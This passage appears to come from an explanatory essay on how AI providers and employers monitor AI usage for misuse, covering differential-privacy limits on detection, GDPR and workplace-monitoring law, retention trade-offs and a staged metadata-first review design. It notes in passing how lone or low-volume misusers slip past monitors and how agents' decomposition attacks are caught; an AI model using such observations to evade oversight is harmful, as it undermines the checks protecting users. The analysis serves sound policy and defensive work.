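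The same definition limits detection. Let D₀ be the records if a certain user is innocent, and D₁ the same records if that user is a misuser. Let F be the outputs that would lead an investigator to accuse the user. The two probabilities are then the investigator's recall and false positive rate:

recall ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

Differential privacy protects misusers as much as everyone else. With ε = 1, recall can be at most 2.7 times the false positive rate, so an investigator who accuses only 0.1% of innocent people could catch at most 0.27% of lone misusers from the output, whatever analysis they use.

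Differential privacy gives weaker protection to groups. The limit on how much the data can change the probability of any result rises from a factor of e^ε for one account to e^(kε) for k coordinated accounts. With ε = 1, the factor for ten accounts is about 22,000, which is too high to protect them in practice. Differentially private analysis could therefore reveal a campaign like the one Anthropic alleged, in which 24,000 accounts were used to copy Claude, but not one careful fraudster. It also protects people only from those who read the output. Somebody still holds the raw conversations, which a thief or a court could obtain.

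### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Three of the principles in its Article 5 bear directly on monitoring:

- **Purpose limitation.** An organisation must collect data for a specified purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. An insurer that logs AI requests to detect leaks couldn't simply use them later to rank its staff by productivity.
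- **Data minimisation.** The data must be limited to what the purpose requires. If a flow log is enough to find bypasses, storing every conversation for the same purpose is hard to defend.
- **Storage limitation.** The organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, so a provider would have to justify 30 days over, say, seven.

Processing also needs a legal basis. Companies that monitor for security often rely on their legitimate interests. Recital 49 of the regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

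The text of conversations raises a harder problem, which Javadi and colleagues described in 2020. The regulation gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but a provider can't know which requests contain such data until it has processed them. Javadi and colleagues thought that only explicit consent from the people concerned was likely to justify this processing, but the provider can't identify those people without processing the data either. They may not be its customers, since a customer's letter to an insurer can describe somebody else's illness. The researchers thought a law requiring providers to monitor might justify the processing instead, because the regulation allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards.

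Employers face additional limits. Employees are rarely free to refuse consent, and Article 88 of the GDPR lets each member state set its own rules on workplace monitoring. In the leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him for private use of a work account. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life. It said that national courts should ask whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. It also required a weightier justification for reading the content of communications than for monitoring their flow.

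Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone except the users from intercepting or storing communications on public networks without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. This probably matters more to a telecoms company that inspects its customers' traffic than to an AI provider, which is the intended recipient of the requests, or to an insurer that inspects its own internal network. The insurer is more likely to be constrained by rules on employment and personal data.

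### How much does retention buy?

Monitoring can harm civil liberties even if nobody abuses the records. People who know that a company stores and analyses their questions may stop asking about abortion, debt or their rights at work, and a detector's error rates don't measure that loss. Others may also find new uses for stored records. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never held their data. The company that monitors usage usually also decides what counts as misuse, so it can broaden the definition without public debate.

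Supporters of monitoring reply that misuse also harms innocent people. A company whose API key is stolen, for example, wants its provider to notice. If providers can't monitor, they may restrict their best models to a few vetted customers, leaving everyone else without access. Supporters can also point out that software does nearly all the reading.

Both arguments have force, and the right choice in a given case depends partly on how much extra misuse the records would reveal. Memory across sessions greatly raised recall in Isak and Dressman's test, but in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark a monitor without memory already caught most decomposition attacks by agents. Anthropic's explanations of its 30-day rule describe the threats well but give no count of campaigns that the stored data exposed. That count would help customers and regulators judge whether the rule is proportionate. The case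 for retention is strongest for models that can help with major cyberattacks and would be much weaker for a model that mainly drafts letters.

### Opening content in stages

A staged design examines metadata first and opens content only when the metadata justifies it. Suppose the insurer's network monitor shows that a laptop sent 45 MB directly to an AI provider.

1. The analyst sees a device number and a volume of data, without the employee's name.
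2. The security software lists the names of the files that the program opened. If they are holiday photos, the analyst closes the case without having read anything.
3. If they look like customer files, the analyst writes down the reason for suspicion and asks for permission to open them. Someone outside the security team decides.
4. The permission covers those files and those days only, and a log that the analyst can't alter records each access.
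5. The company tells the employee afterwards and deletes whatever turned out to be irrelevant.

The provider with a million accounts could use the same order, letting its classifier read only the accounts that a metadata check has flagged. If this check is as accurate as the earlier history check (an invented 70% recall and 1% false positive rate, with independent errors), the provider finds the same misusers as when it required both alarms, but its software reads far less text.

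| Design | Accounts whose text software reads | Accounts a person opens | Innocent people among those | Misusers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything | 1,000,000 | About 1,080 | About 1,000 | 80 |
| Metadata check first | About 10,070 | About 66 | About 10 | 56 |

The staged design leaves the text of 99% of accounts unread, but it finds fewer misusers. Independence between its two stages is more plausible than between two classifiers that read the same text. The weakest assumption is that the metadata check catches 70% of misusers. Someone who writes a few scam letters a day has the same metadata as an ordinary user, and if the check caught only 10% of misusers, the design would find about eight. The design is much better suited to detecting stolen keys, bulk copying and bypasses than a forbidden purpose behind ordinary requests.

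Staging also limits who reads the text, but not necessarily how much the provider stores. The provider can open last week's conversations after an alert only if it has kept everyone's. It could start storing an account's text only once the metadata looked suspicious, but the earlier parts of a decomposed task would be gone. OpenAI comes close to this approach by reserving the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers. Its written notice is fair to honest customers but gives dishonest ones time to leave.

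Recording the reasons is useful only if somebody checks them. Anthropic says that reviewers can't suppress or change its record of who opened which conversation. An independent auditor could reconcile that record with the list of alerts, and any conversation that a reviewer opened without an alert would need an explanation. The auditor could also calculate the share of opened accounts that turned out to contain misuse. That share is 85% in the staged example, and a fall to 20% might mean that reviewers had started to open accounts on weak evidence.

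However, a strict rule against opening content without individual suspicion would end the random checks used to estimate how much misuse the alerts miss, because those checks have to include people nobody suspects. OpenAI's documentation describes a partial solution for one of its services, where the company may keep a sample of requests, along with flagged ones, for automated review only. A provider that needs people to read the sample could first remove names and account details, and forbid the readers to trace anyone unless they find something seriously harmful. People in the sample would still lose some privacy, so the sample should be no larger than the estimate requires.
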